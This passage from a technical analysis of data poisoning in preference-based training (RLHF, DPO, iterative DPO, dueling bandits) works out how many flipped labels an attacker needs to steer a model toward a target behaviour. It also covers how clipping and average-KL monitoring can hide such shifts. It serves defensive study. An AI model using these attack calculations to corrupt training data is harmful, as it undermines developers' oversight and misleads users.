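| 2 | 90% | 3,600 | 1,080 |
| 3 | 98% | 784 | 235 |

The attacker needs about 4,300 flips in total, or 7% of all labels. If the starting model had written all 60,000 pairs in advance, as in offline training, the attacker would have needed 9,000. Training in rounds roughly halves the number of flips needed, but 70% of the 4,300 occur in the first round, before any flip has affected the model.

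The number of flips the attacker needs depends on how the developer extends the run. If the rounds become ten times larger, the attacker needs ten times as many flips. If the developer adds more rounds of the same size, the first round needs as many flips as before, and each later round adds about 235 flips as long as the behaviour's share stays at 98%. The total still grows linearly, by about 1.2% of the added labels. It could level off only if the behaviour's share kept rising towards 100%, which the penalty for moving away from the reference model may prevent.

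### Damage without control

An attacker who only wants to do damage can benefit from batches. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) describes an adversary who sets every reward to zero from the start of the run to the end of some batch. The learner then knows nothing about the arms and must choose blindly for the whole next batch. In the geometric schedule above, corrupting the first 1,533 rewards spoils the learner's choices in the remaining 58,467 rounds. With equal batches, corrupting the first 20,000 rewards spoils only the next 20,000 rounds.

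The paper concludes that with a corruption budget of C, the regret of any learner with M batches is at least of order

$$T^{1/M}\big(K + C^{\,1-1/M}\big).$$

With three batches, 60,000 rounds and a corruption budget C of 1,000, the part that depends on C is about 3,900, ignoring constants. Learners that update after every round can keep this term proportional to C, so with three batches each unit of corruption does roughly four times as much harm. With fewer batches, an attacker needs a larger budget to install a chosen target, but the learner also recovers more slowly from bad data.

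### Two chances to change the plan

An adaptive attacker has two advantages, and batching removes only part of one. The first is seeing each comparison before deciding whether to flip it. In round one of the example, an attacker who sees the honest labels flips only pairs that the target lost, and needs 3,000 flips. A second attacker knows which pairs involve the target but must choose the flips before the labels arrive, and so also reverses some of the target's wins. On average, ten of these flips turn seven losses into wins and three wins into losses, a net gain of four, so the second attacker needs 7,500 flips. A dishonest labeller who reads both responses and follows a fixed rule has the first advantage no matter how rarely the model updates.

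The bandit attacker's second advantage is seeing how the learner reacts after every label, which lets the attacker stop as soon as the rival drops out. Someone attacking a three-round run has to guess how large a majority the first round needs and can correct the guess only twice. If 55% would have been enough in the example, aiming for 60% wastes 500 flips in the first round. With Meta's 15 versions, an attacker could correct the guess 14 times.

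Having few rounds also limits attacks that work in stages. In the earlier example, a brand starts at one response in a million and becomes ten times as common each round, so three rounds would bring it to only one in a thousand.

An attacker who misses the first round can't make up for it by corrupting labels in the second. Dong and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues keep comparisons from earlier rounds in the training data, so the honest labels from round one still count. Suppose those labels recorded 7,000 losses and 3,000 wins for the behaviour, and training then reduced its share of responses to 10%. Round two contains 3,600 pairs in which just one response shows the behaviour. Even if the attacker makes it win all of them, its total over both rounds is 6,600 wins and 7,000 losses.

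These figures are calculated from assumed values. A direct test would train a language model for several rounds with the same number of flips in every run, choosing the flips in advance in some runs and revising them after each round in others. None of the studies cited so far includes this test, though another study may.

### Labels that arrive late

Batching can also be treated as a delay, since the learner receives each label some time after the comparison. Oh (2026), in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context*, studies a dueling bandit whose labels may be both late and false. The learner weights comparisons much as RCDB does. With d features, its regret is at most of order

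$$d\,\big(\sqrt{T} + C + D\big),$$

leaving out logarithms, where C is the number of flips and D measures the delays. If the delays are random and independent, D is their average length. If an adversary chooses them, D is the square root of their total. The learner doesn't have to know which kind it faces, but tuning it for this guarantee requires the overall size of both the delays and the corruption.

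The second kind covers batches. In a batch of 20,000, the first label is delayed by 19,999 rounds and the last by none, for a total delay of about 200 million rounds. Three batches make 600 million, so D, the square root of the total, is about 24,500, compared with 245 for √T. In general, M equal batches give D = T/√(2M), which for a fixed M is again linear in T. Multiplying D by even three, for three features, gives more than the 60,000 rounds in the run, so the bound guarantees nothing for batches of this size.

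Oh argues that delay and corruption reinforce each other, because each false label has more influence when few labels have arrived. However, the bound only adds the two effects. It limits the regret of a learner built to resist attacks, and doesn't give the number of label flips needed to control an ordinary learner.

Delaying updates hides an attack's results from the attacker and gives the developer time to check the labels before training on them. Xiong and colleagues put the usual agreement between human labellers at around 70%, so a second labeller would dispute about 30% of honest labels. In the example, the attacker flips 3,000 labels in the first round, which is 15% of that round's labels. If the attacker flipped labels regardless of whether a second labeller would dispute them, the disagreement rate would rise to about 36%. A developer who knew the normal rate could detect that rise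 about four times in five by having 400 labels checked. The 69 flips that are enough against RUCB when it updates after every label would raise the rate by only about 0.05 percentage points, too little to detect even by rechecking all 60,000 labels.

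## KL regularization to a fixed reference policy: how far poisoned labels can move the model

Online RLHF and DPO penalise the model for departing from its reference policy, which makes the attack harder in two ways. The target has to look much better than its rivals, whereas in a bandit attack it only has to look slightly better. The penalty also keeps the model sampling the rivals, so honest labels that favour them over the target keep arriving throughout training.

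### The lead a target needs

For a single prompt, define a new policy by multiplying each response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

Solving this for r(y) and putting the result into the training objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

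Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so π* is the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues used this exact solution to derive DPO.

Suppose that all the other responses have equal rewards and the target's reward is higher by Δ. The target's odds are then its reference odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. To raise its probability from q to p, an attacker needs a lead of

$$\Delta = \beta\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right],$$

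which is β times the change in the target's log-odds. A response with a reference probability of one in a million has log-odds of −13.8, and one with a probability of one half has log-odds of 0, so the lead is 13.8β. The Bradley–Terry model converts that lead into the win rate that the labels have to record.

| Reference probability of the target | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51.1% | 61.3% | 99% |
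| One in 10,000 | 52.3% | 71.5% | 99.99% |
| One in a million | 53.4% | 79.9% | 99.9999% |
| One in 10³⁰ | 66.6% | 99.9% | Above 99.9999% |

(The table gives the recorded win rate that brings the target to a probability of one half.)

At β = 0.01 the penalty offers little protection. Winning 54 of 100 comparisons is enough to raise a response from one in a million outputs to more than half, and a response that people like exactly as much as its rivals would win at least that many by luck about a quarter of the time. The same increase requires winning four in five comparisons at β = 0.1, the value that Dong and colleagues use, and losing no more than one in a million at β = 1.

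The last row of the table is for one exact response of 100 tokens, each with a reference probability of one half. The formula also covers a behaviour that many responses share, such as recommending a brand, if those responses all have the same lead. The reference probability is then that of the whole group, which may be as high as 1%, so the attacker needs a far smaller lead.

### A ceiling on the reward

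An attacker can meet even the requirement at β = 1 by making the target win every comparison. The Bradley–Terry fit then has no finite solution. Each further training step widens the target's lead, and only a weight penalty, early stopping or an explicit limit keeps that lead bounded.

Bounding the reward guarantees a limit on how far the model can move, however many labels are false. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and proves that the best policy for any such reward function gives each response between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times its reference probability. At β = 1 the upper factor is 2.7, so a one-in-a-million response stays below three in a million even if the attacker controls every label. At β = 0.1 the factor is 22,000, and the response can reach about 2%. At β = 0.01 the factor is about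 10⁴³, which is too large to constrain the model in practice.

The guarantee depends on the developer restricting the fitted reward to that range. If honest rewards differ by more than 1, the restriction also prevents the model from learning some true differences.

### Rivals that never drop out

The attacker against RUCB could stop flipping labels because the learner eventually compared the target only with itself. Under the KL penalty, every response that the reference policy can produce keeps a positive probability, however low its reward. The training loop therefore keeps comparing the target with its rivals, and honest labellers keep preferring the rivals.

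Let w be the target's honest win rate, $\tilde w$ the recorded rate that the attacker needs and p the target's probability under the current policy. If the policy writes both responses in each pair, one of them is the target and the other isn't in a share 2p(1 − p) of pairs. The attacker therefore has to flip a share

$$2p(1-p)(\tilde w - w)$$

of all labels. Take the one-in-a-million target at β = 0.1, and suppose it honestly wins 30% of its comparisons. Holding it at one half requires a recorded rate of 80%. Half of all pairs are mixed, and the attacker has to flip half the labels on those, which makes a quarter of all labels. That is 250,000 flips in a million labels and 250 million in a billion. The attack on a two-armed RUCB needed 81 and 107.

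The total number of poisoned labels grows linearly with T, but an attacker can lower the rate by aiming for a higher probability of the target response. When nearly every response is the target, few pairs contain both a target and a non-target response.

| Target's share of responses | Recorded win rate needed | Labels flipped, policy writes both responses | Labels flipped, reference policy writes one |
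|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 8.3% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 80% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 83% | 9.6% | 48% |
| 99% | 86% | 1.1% | 56% |
| 99.9% | 89% | 0.12% | 59% |

Raising the target from half of all responses to 99.9% requires a recorded win rate only nine percentage points higher, and the number of flips needed falls from 250,000 per million labels to about 1,200. That number still grows linearly with the number of labels, but for a run of a million labels it is not far from what some of the bandit attacks need.

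In the last column, one response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. Wu and colleagues' algorithm chooses pairs this way, and Xiong and colleagues allow it. The reference policy almost never produces this target, so the number of mixed pairs grows as the current policy produces it more often. When the current policy produces it 99.9% of the time, the attacker has to flip 59% of all labels, about 500 times as many as when the current policy generates both responses. This arrangement keeps supplying honest evidence about the alternatives, though neither paper proposes it as a defence against poisoning.

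These calculations rest on several assumptions:

- All non-target responses have the same reward, and the target honestly beats each of them at the same rate.
- Training reaches the exact optimum, and there are enough labels for the fitted reward to match the recorded win rate.
- The attacker sees every label and flips only the target's losses.
- The target is already common enough to appear in comparisons, which a one-in-a-million response at first is not.

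Linear growth also requires a limit on the target's lead. Without one, an attacker who made the target win every comparison could widen its lead throughout the run. The target's share would approach 100%, mixed pairs would become rarer, and the total number of flips could grow more slowly than T. If the lead can't exceed 2 at β = 0.1, the target's share stops at 99.8%, and holding it there takes about 2,400 flips per million labels.

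### After the attack stops

If each update uses only fresh labels, the attack's effect disappears almost at once. The next round of labels gives the honest win rate of 30%, a lead of −0.85. At β = 0.1, the target's probability falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, below where it started. With a fixed reference policy, the best policy depends only on the reference and the current reward estimate, so the model's earlier behaviour has no lasting influence.

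Published recipes usually keep the old labels, which makes the attack's effect last longer but doesn't make it easier to hold the target at one half. The attacker still has to keep the whole record at 80%, and each new mixed pair enters it at the honest 30% unless the attacker intervenes. Suppose the attacker holds the target at one half for 20,000 labels, about 10,000 of them on mixed pairs, and then stops. If the model updates continuously on the full record, the target's share falls to 10% after about 2,500 further labels.

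The target takes about 28,000 labels to fall to 1%. As it becomes rarer, fewer comparisons show that people dislike it, and the false labels stay in the data with few honest labels to offset them. An attacker who cares only about the finished model can avoid this decline by continuing to poison labels until training ends.

### Adding comparisons to a fixed dataset

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, work out how many added comparisons are enough to teach a policy the attacker chooses, with and without a KL penalty. The attacker knows the clean dataset, the reference policy and the training method, and can write response pairs with any difference in features. Training happens once, after the attacker has finished.

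Rewards are weighted sums of features. At the false weights the attacker wants, the clean comparisons pull the fit back towards the honest weights, and the added comparisons have to cancel that pull. If an added winner leads its loser by x under the false weights, it contributes

$$\frac{x}{1+e^x}.$$

This is at most 0.278, reached at x = 1.28. A smaller lead gives a weaker push, and so does a larger one, because the model already fits the label and learns little from it. Reaching a given set of weights therefore takes at least the honest pull divided by 0.278.

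In an earlier example, honest labellers preferred a brand recommendation in 20% of 1,000 comparisons, and an attacker wanted to raise that to 60%. The attacker could do this by flipping 400 labels or by adding 1,000 ordinary comparisons that the recommendation wins. With optimally designed pairs, the honest pull is 162 and the attacker needs to add about 580 pairs, each with a feature difference about three times as large as in the honest pairs. All three attack sizes grow in proportion to the clean dataset.

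The KL penalty enters through the weights. A target policy further from the reference, or a larger β, requires larger reward differences. For RLHF with the penalty, Nika and colleagues' upper bound has one term that grows with

$$\beta^2\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\dagger\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \varepsilon'\big)^2,$$

where $\pi^\dagger$ is the attacker's target policy and ε′ is the allowed error, and another that grows with the number of clean comparisons, n. Doubling β can therefore quadruple the first term. Without the penalty, the target has to be deterministic, and the bound depends on the number of possible situations and actions, which makes it useless for a language model.

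A simpler version of the regularized bound gives a sense of scale. If the target reward's weights have norm W, it is enough to add

$$\frac{\lambda W^2 + 2nW}{0.278}$$

comparisons when each prompt gets a single response, where λ is the strength of a separate penalty on the reward model's weights. With λ and W both 1, an attacker who writes the whole dataset needs four comparisons. With 100,000 clean comparisons already there, the bound is about 720,000. It is pessimistic because it supposes that every clean comparison opposes the target as strongly as possible.

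For DPO, the sufficient number also grows with n, multiplied by β. Nika and colleagues prove a lower bound for DPO too, but it subtracts n, so it is uninformative for large datasets. With a weight penalty of 1 and a target ten units from the reference in parameter space, the bound is about 360 − n, ignoring the tolerance. They find that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the target moves away from the reference policy, but this result has the same weakness. With 100,000 clean comparisons, the same calculation gives a meaningful bound only if the target is at least 167 units away.

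### Changes that the average hides

The KL penalty is an average over prompts. If training raises a response's probability on one prompt from one in a million to one half, the divergence on that prompt is 6.2. If that prompt makes up one in 10,000 training prompts, the average rises by only 0.0006.

This doesn't weaken a fixed penalty, because the objective weights a rare prompt's reward and divergence by the same small frequency. The win rates in the first table therefore still apply. But a developer who watches the average divergence would miss the change. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that developers often adjust β during training to keep the average near a chosen value. A change on one prompt in 10,000 barely affects that average, so β wouldn't rise in response. A response that appears only occasionally also adds little divergence. Raising it from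 one in a million to 1% of outputs produces a divergence of just 0.08.

Training code also only approximates the KL penalty. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyses the common practice of estimating the divergence from samples and clipping the log-ratio between the two policies. Clipping reduces noise but introduces an error that more data doesn't remove.

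Clipping the log-ratio can help an attacker whose target response has a very low reference probability. Suppose the code caps a whole response's log-ratio at 5. Raising the target's probability from one in a million to one half needs an unclipped log-ratio of 13.1, so the clip removes most of the penalty. If training maximises the clipped objective, the target needs a reward lead of 4.7β instead of 13.8β. The recorded win rate it needs falls from 80% to 62% at β = 0.1, and from 99.9999% to 99.1% at β = 1.

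### Rewards with extreme errors

Kwa and colleagues identify a more basic failure. They treat the learned reward as the sum of true usefulness and an error, and ask whether a KL penalty keeps the error from dominating. This depends on how often the reference policy's outputs receive extreme scores. A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-ct}$ for every positive $c$. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as you like.

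With a heavy tail, where the chance of a score above t is $1/t^2$, one response in a trillion scores above a million. A policy that produces those responses once in 100,000 outputs gains at least 10 in average reward, yet its divergence from the reference is only 0.00015. With a light tail, where the chance is $e^{-t}$, the same gain needs a divergence of about 10 however extreme the chosen responses are, because their probability falls exponentially as their scores rise. A heavy tail also makes Z in the formula for π* infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no best policy.

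If true usefulness is light-tailed, a policy of this kind can have a very high measured reward while being no more useful than the original model. Training may not find it, because many other policies also score well. A bounded reward prevents this problem.

To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues tested Starling 7B-alpha and a reward model built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random text. They also searched for sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's text. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, despite a KL divergence of 13.35.

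Nobody had poisoned these models, so the tests don't show whether false labels could create extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues do show that true usefulness can grow without limit as β approaches zero if the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness. An attacker would break the independence condition by choosing errors that favour responses people dislike.

### Logarithmic regret by a different measure

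*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that the regret of KL-UCB, a KL-regularized learner, grows with log T, where earlier analyses gave √T. KL-UCB estimates rewards from all past data, adds an exploration bonus and puts the result into the formula for π*. Low regret allowed the bandit attacks to succeed with little corruption, but it does not by itself show that an attacker can take over a KL-regularized learner with total corruption that grows only with log T.

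That doesn't follow, because Zhao and colleagues measure regret against π* and include the KL penalty. By the identity at the start of this section's derivation, a round's regret is exactly $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, so a learner that always plays π* has zero regret, no matter how often it picks an inferior response. Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and 0 and equal reference probabilities. At β = 1, π* picks the worse one 27% of the time. Over a million rounds, a learner playing π* would pick it about 269,000 times and still have zero regularized regret.

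In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the learner's performance: logarithmic regret on the regularized objective may not mean low ordinary regret. An attacker who has to corrupt every non-target round must intervene in all 269,000 of those rounds to keep a target ahead by 1.

How much this matters depends on β. At β = 0.1, π* picks the worse response only 45 times in a million rounds. This count grows linearly with T, reaching 45,000 in a billion rounds, but in a run of ordinary length it is no larger than the logarithmic bounds for UCB.

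Ji and colleagues find a similar transition in the regret. With K arms and T rounds, if β is above about $\sqrt{K/T}$, KL-UCB's regret is at most of order $(K/\beta)\log^2 T$, and no algorithm can do better than order $(K/\beta)\log T$. Below that value, the penalty has little effect and the regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, as for an ordinary bandit. For ten arms and a million rounds, the transition is at about β = 0.003.

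Regret is low under this objective because the loss grows roughly with the square of the error in estimated reward. A learner that misjudges the reward difference between two equally likely responses by δ loses only about $\delta^2/(8\beta)$. With $n$ observations, the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the sum of the squared errors grows only logarithmically. This calculation assumes that the errors come from random noise. A persistent bias from poisoned labels doesn't shrink with more data, and the theorem doesn't bound its effect.

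Results for comparisons have much larger constants. Wu and colleagues prove logarithmic regret for a learner that sees only preference labels and needs no exploration bonus, because the KL penalty already keeps its choices random. But their bound for general preferences includes a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Even in a simple problem, the bound would exceed the 60,000 labels in a run like Dong and colleagues'.

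The penalty can also help an attacker who has a fixed number of false labels. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, the earlier paper by Zhao and colleagues, shows that learning a policy within ε of the regularized optimum takes on the order of 1/(βε) observations, compared with 1/ε² in previous analyses, if the reference policy covers the possible responses well. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, that is 10,000 observations instead of a million, ignoring other factors. If a developer then collects a hundredth as many labels, each false label makes up a hundred times as large a share of the data.

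### Corruption and regularization together

Theoretical work has mostly treated corrupted feedback and KL regularization separately. Ni and Lai bound the harm from C flipped labels in online RLHF, but their objective has no KL penalty. Ji and colleagues include the penalty but assume uncorrupted rewards.

*KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) shows that sampling from a KL-regularized policy is differentially private, which means that changing one person's data has only a limited effect on the probability of any output. The formula for π* explains this limit, because if false labels change every estimated reward by at most δ, no response's probability changes by more than a factor of $e^{2\delta/\beta}$.

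Suppose each label can change any reward by at most 0.001, and the effects add up. At β = 0.1, one false label changes a response's probability by at most about 2%, and 100 change it by a factor of at most 7.4. For a thousand false labels, the limit is a factor of 485 million, which is too large to offer any protection. At β = 1, the limit for a thousand is only 7.4. KL regularization therefore protects well against one dishonest labeller, but the protection weakens quickly as the number of false labels grows.

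*Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (Halder, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for a bandit with a different penalty. The learner is a version of Exp3 with a minimum probability for every arm and a penalty that rises steeply as any arm's probability approaches zero. If the total corruption grows more slowly than √T, the share of rounds given to each arm still converges to the same value as it would without corruption. By contrast, an attacker with a logarithmic budget can take control of UCB.

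The learner tolerates more corruption by exploring more. With three arms, $T = 10^6$ rounds and a corruption budget of $3T^{1/4}$, or about 95, it pulls every arm in at least 1.8% of rounds, or about 18,000 times, so the corruption barely changes any arm's average. Its regret bound is about 200,000, a fifth of the largest possible loss.

Halder and colleagues explain that an entropy penalty, which is a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, isn't enough for their proof. The penalty keeps the sampling probabilities close to their intended values in absolute terms, but an arm whose intended probability is tiny can still end up with many times that probability, or a small fraction of it. Most of a language model's possible responses have tiny probabilities, including the one-in-a-million target.

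## Iterative DPO when the reference moves each round

With a fixed reference policy, a response that wins 57% of its comparisons gains a set amount of probability and then stops gaining, however many rounds the developer runs. If each round instead uses the previous round's model as its reference, the gains accumulate.

Developers may want to let the reference move because it can improve results. In the experiments in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), a moving reference gave better results than a fixed one on the kind of problem used in training. In the paper's account, the choice controls how far the model can move from the original, since a fixed reference keeps it nearby in every round, while a moving one limits the change in each round but not the total.

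### Why n rounds act like one round with β/n

Let $\pi_0$ be the original model. Suppose that training reaches the exact optimum in every round and learns the same reward r each time. The first round gives $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$. If k rounds have given $\pi_k \propto \pi_0\,e^{kr/\beta}$, the next round uses $\pi_k$ as its reference and gives

$$\pi_{k+1} \;\propto\; \pi_k\,e^{r/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_0\,e^{(k+1)r/\beta}.$$

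By induction, n rounds produce $\pi_n \propto \pi_0\,e^{nr/\beta}$, the same policy as one round with β divided by n. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for models trained with rewards from a program that checks their answers, for example to maths problems.

If β = 0.1 and a target response leads all its rivals by 0.3, which corresponds to a 57% win rate, each round multiplies the target's odds by $e^3$, or about 20. A response that starts at one in a million reaches 20 in a million after one round, 403 in a million after two, 0.8% after three, 14% after four and 77% after five. With a fixed reference, it would stay at 20 in a million.

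The table gives the win rate a response needs in every round's labels to rise from a probability of one in a million to one half.

| Rounds | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.9% | 99.9999% |
| 3 | 61.3% | 99.0% |
| 5 | 56.9% | 94.1% |
| 15 | 52.3% | 71.5% |

Limiting the reward also gives less protection when the reference moves each round. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 1, one round can multiply a response's probability by at most about 2.7, but fifteen rounds can multiply it by up to about 3.3 million.

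The reward can change between rounds. If the target's lead is $\Delta_k$ in round k, its log-odds after n rounds have changed by $(\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_n)/\beta$. The sum includes honest rounds. If honest labellers prefer the target in 30% of comparisons, one round of their labels gives a lead of −0.85, which cancels nearly three rounds with a lead of 0.3. If they have no preference, the lead is zero and the target's log-odds stay where the attacker left them. With a fixed reference and only fresh labels, the target's probability would immediately return to one in a million.

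This process has no natural stopping point. With two responses whose rewards are 1 and 0, repeated rounds push the better one's share towards 100%. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) gives the same update for iterative DPO and describes it as moving steadily closer to a policy proportional to $e^r$. The update doesn't converge to that policy, which would pick the better response only 73% of the time.

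### What the attack would cost

When the reference moves each round, a recorded win rate of 50% is enough to hold the target at any level it has reached, and any higher win rate keeps raising it. With a fixed reference, the attacker had to keep the recorded win rate at 80% to hold the target at one half.

Suppose each round has 20,000 prompts, the current model writes both responses to each prompt, and honest labellers prefer the target 30% of the time. In every round, the attacker flips enough labels to raise the target's recorded win rate to 57.4%.

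| Round | Target's share at the start | Pairs with exactly one target response | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.002% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.04% | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 319 | 88 |
| 5 | 14% | 4,815 | 1,321 |
| 6 | 77% | 7,175 | 1,969 |
| 7 | 98.5% | 591 | 162 |
| 8 | 99.92% | 30 | 8 |
| 9 | 99.996% | 1.5 | 0.4 |

In this calculation, the attack needs about 3,550 flips in total, or 2% of 180,000 labels, and further rounds add almost none. The amount of corruption needed against RUCB also nearly stopped growing once RUCB duelled the target only with itself. The number of flips still grows with the size of a round, and rounds of 200,000 prompts would need ten times as many.

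The first rows of the table couldn't happen as written, because labels can reward only responses that appear in the data. In the exact theory, any starting probability above zero is enough, but Shu and colleagues point out that a finite sample needs about log(1/δ)/p responses to have a 1 − δ chance of including a response of probability p. If p is one in a million, a 95% chance requires about 3 million responses, and the round has only 40,000. The attacker therefore needs a target that starts at perhaps 0.04%, or one that shares features with something more common.

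The other idealisations matter less, or their effects are harder to predict. The rivals don't have to be equally good, since Shu and colleagues show that if every target response leads every other response by at least some gap, the target's odds grow at least as fast as that gap implies. But real training stops short of the optimum, and a win rate estimated from 16 pairs is mostly noise.

The result also depends on whether the developer keeps training on old labels. The algorithm in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* trains each round on all comparisons so far, even if the reference moves. A false label from round one then affects the model again in every later round, so an attacker gains more from flipping early labels than late ones.

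### Traits that grow when training continues from the last model

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson et al., 2026) tested whether repeated training strengthens a tendency a model already has. Its DPO experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and four traits: "lucky" (superstitious optimism), "bliss" (a mystical, effusive tone), misalignment and misanthropy.

Roe and colleagues first trained the initial model on 100 comparisons to give it a trait. The chosen responses came from a dataset that displayed the trait, and the rejected ones came from the initial model. Each later cycle used 40 to 160 new pairs, with chosen responses from the previous cycle's model and rejected ones from the initial model. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly the answers to 12 test questions showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score in the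 fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than after the first cycle, which seeded the trait.

In the continual version, each cycle started from the previous model and used it as the reference. The lucky trait was amplified in every run with 80 or more pairs per cycle. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy moderately, and misalignment barely. When each cycle instead started from the initial model and used that as the reference, traits mostly stayed level. Scores rose only in runs that combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset in each cycle, and they stopped rising after the second cycle.

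Amplification somewhat reduced the quality of the text. The judge's coherence scores mostly stayed high under continual DPO, but in the example Roe and colleagues examined, sentences became very short by the fourth cycle. Coherence fell sharply in three lucky runs with small β and many pairs. A developer who looked only at the coherence score could miss the change in most of the other runs.

These results agree with the β/n formula in direction, but they don't confirm it. *RLVF* (2024) derives that if one model writes the chosen responses and another writes the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is $\log(\pi_{\text{chosen}}/\pi_{\text{rejected}})$. In the restarted version, exact training would therefore multiply the previous model's log-odds difference from the initial model by 1/β. Roe and colleagues used β from 0.025 to 0.4, so the traits should have grown by a factor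 of 2.5 to 40 per cycle even with restarts.

They didn't, probably because training stopped far from the optimum. With two pairs per batch and one pass through the data, 40 to 160 pairs allow only 20 to 80 gradient steps. A model that restarts from the initial model each cycle can move only that many steps away from it, while one that continues adds each cycle's steps to the last. The exception fits this explanation, since its cycles were longer and its learning rate didn't decay.

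The experiment also changed the starting weights and the reference together, so we can't tell which mattered. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) give a hint in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter model, with a larger reward model standing in for human labellers. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model each round was most robust, while policies that continued from the last round often failed to recover from early mistakes in the reward model. Their KL penalty was only 0.0001, too weak for the choice of reference to matter much, so the starting weights probably explain most of that difference.

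### A preference for recent outputs is not an attack

Roe and colleagues' setup resembles one in which an attacker controls every label and always favours the newer model. An attacker who flips labels in a real training run has a harder task.

- Every comparison in the experiment pushes the same way. An attacker who controls a small share of labels has to overcome honest ones, which may oppose the target.
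- The label depends on which model wrote the response and not on what the response says. The reward therefore changes as the model changes, whereas an attacker promoting a brand wants the same thing in every round.
- The seed data contained chosen responses that already displayed the trait, which an attacker who can only flip labels couldn't add.

The lucky trait still grew when Roe and colleagues took the rejected responses from the model two cycles back instead of from the initial model. DPO pushes the model further along any difference between the chosen and rejected responses, even one too small to show up in the trait score.

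Some iterative methods build in a similar preference. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a scheme in which the model's reward for a response is the log-probability it already gives that response. If the current model were the reference and each round were trained to the exact optimum, each round would multiply the log-odds between any two responses by 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1, a response that leads its only rival by 60% to 40% would reach 98.9% in one round. An attacker who got the target slightly ahead could then stop, because further training would widen the lead.

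Labeling errors that no attacker caused can build up in the same way. *CREAM* (2024) reports that models which label their own outputs become overconfident, particularly small ones with around 7 billion parameters, and that the resulting false labels accumulate over the rounds. To limit this, its method relies less on labels that disagree with those an earlier round's model would have given. This might not catch a bias that stays the same between rounds.

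### Random flips over three rounds

*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) measured how label noise affects iterative DPO with a moving reference. Fu and Xue trained Llama 3.2-3B for three rounds at β = 0.1, starting from 12,000 comparisons in Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. After each round, the current model wrote new responses, a 13-billion-parameter reward model ranked them, and Fu and Xue flipped each resulting label with probability p.

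They then used a weighted average of the parameters of all the models so far as the reference, instead of the previous round's model alone. They fitted the averaging weights to preference data. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4.1-nano preferred to those of the model before DPO.

| Flip rate p | Standard, round 1 | Standard, round 2 | Standard, round 3 | Merged, round 2 | Merged, round 3 |
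|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 0.1 | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 0.3 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 0.5 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 0.7 | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

(The first round is the same for both methods because there are no earlier rounds to merge.)

The clearest evidence of accumulation is at a flip rate of 0.7, where most labels are false. The first round does little harm, but the win rate falls by 6.4 points over the next two rounds. At 0.5 the labels carry no information, and the scores stay near 50%. The 1.8-point decline in the third round at a flip rate of 0.1 is less certain, because chance moves a win rate by about 1.6 points with a thousand test prompts, and Fu and Xue give no error bars for these scores.

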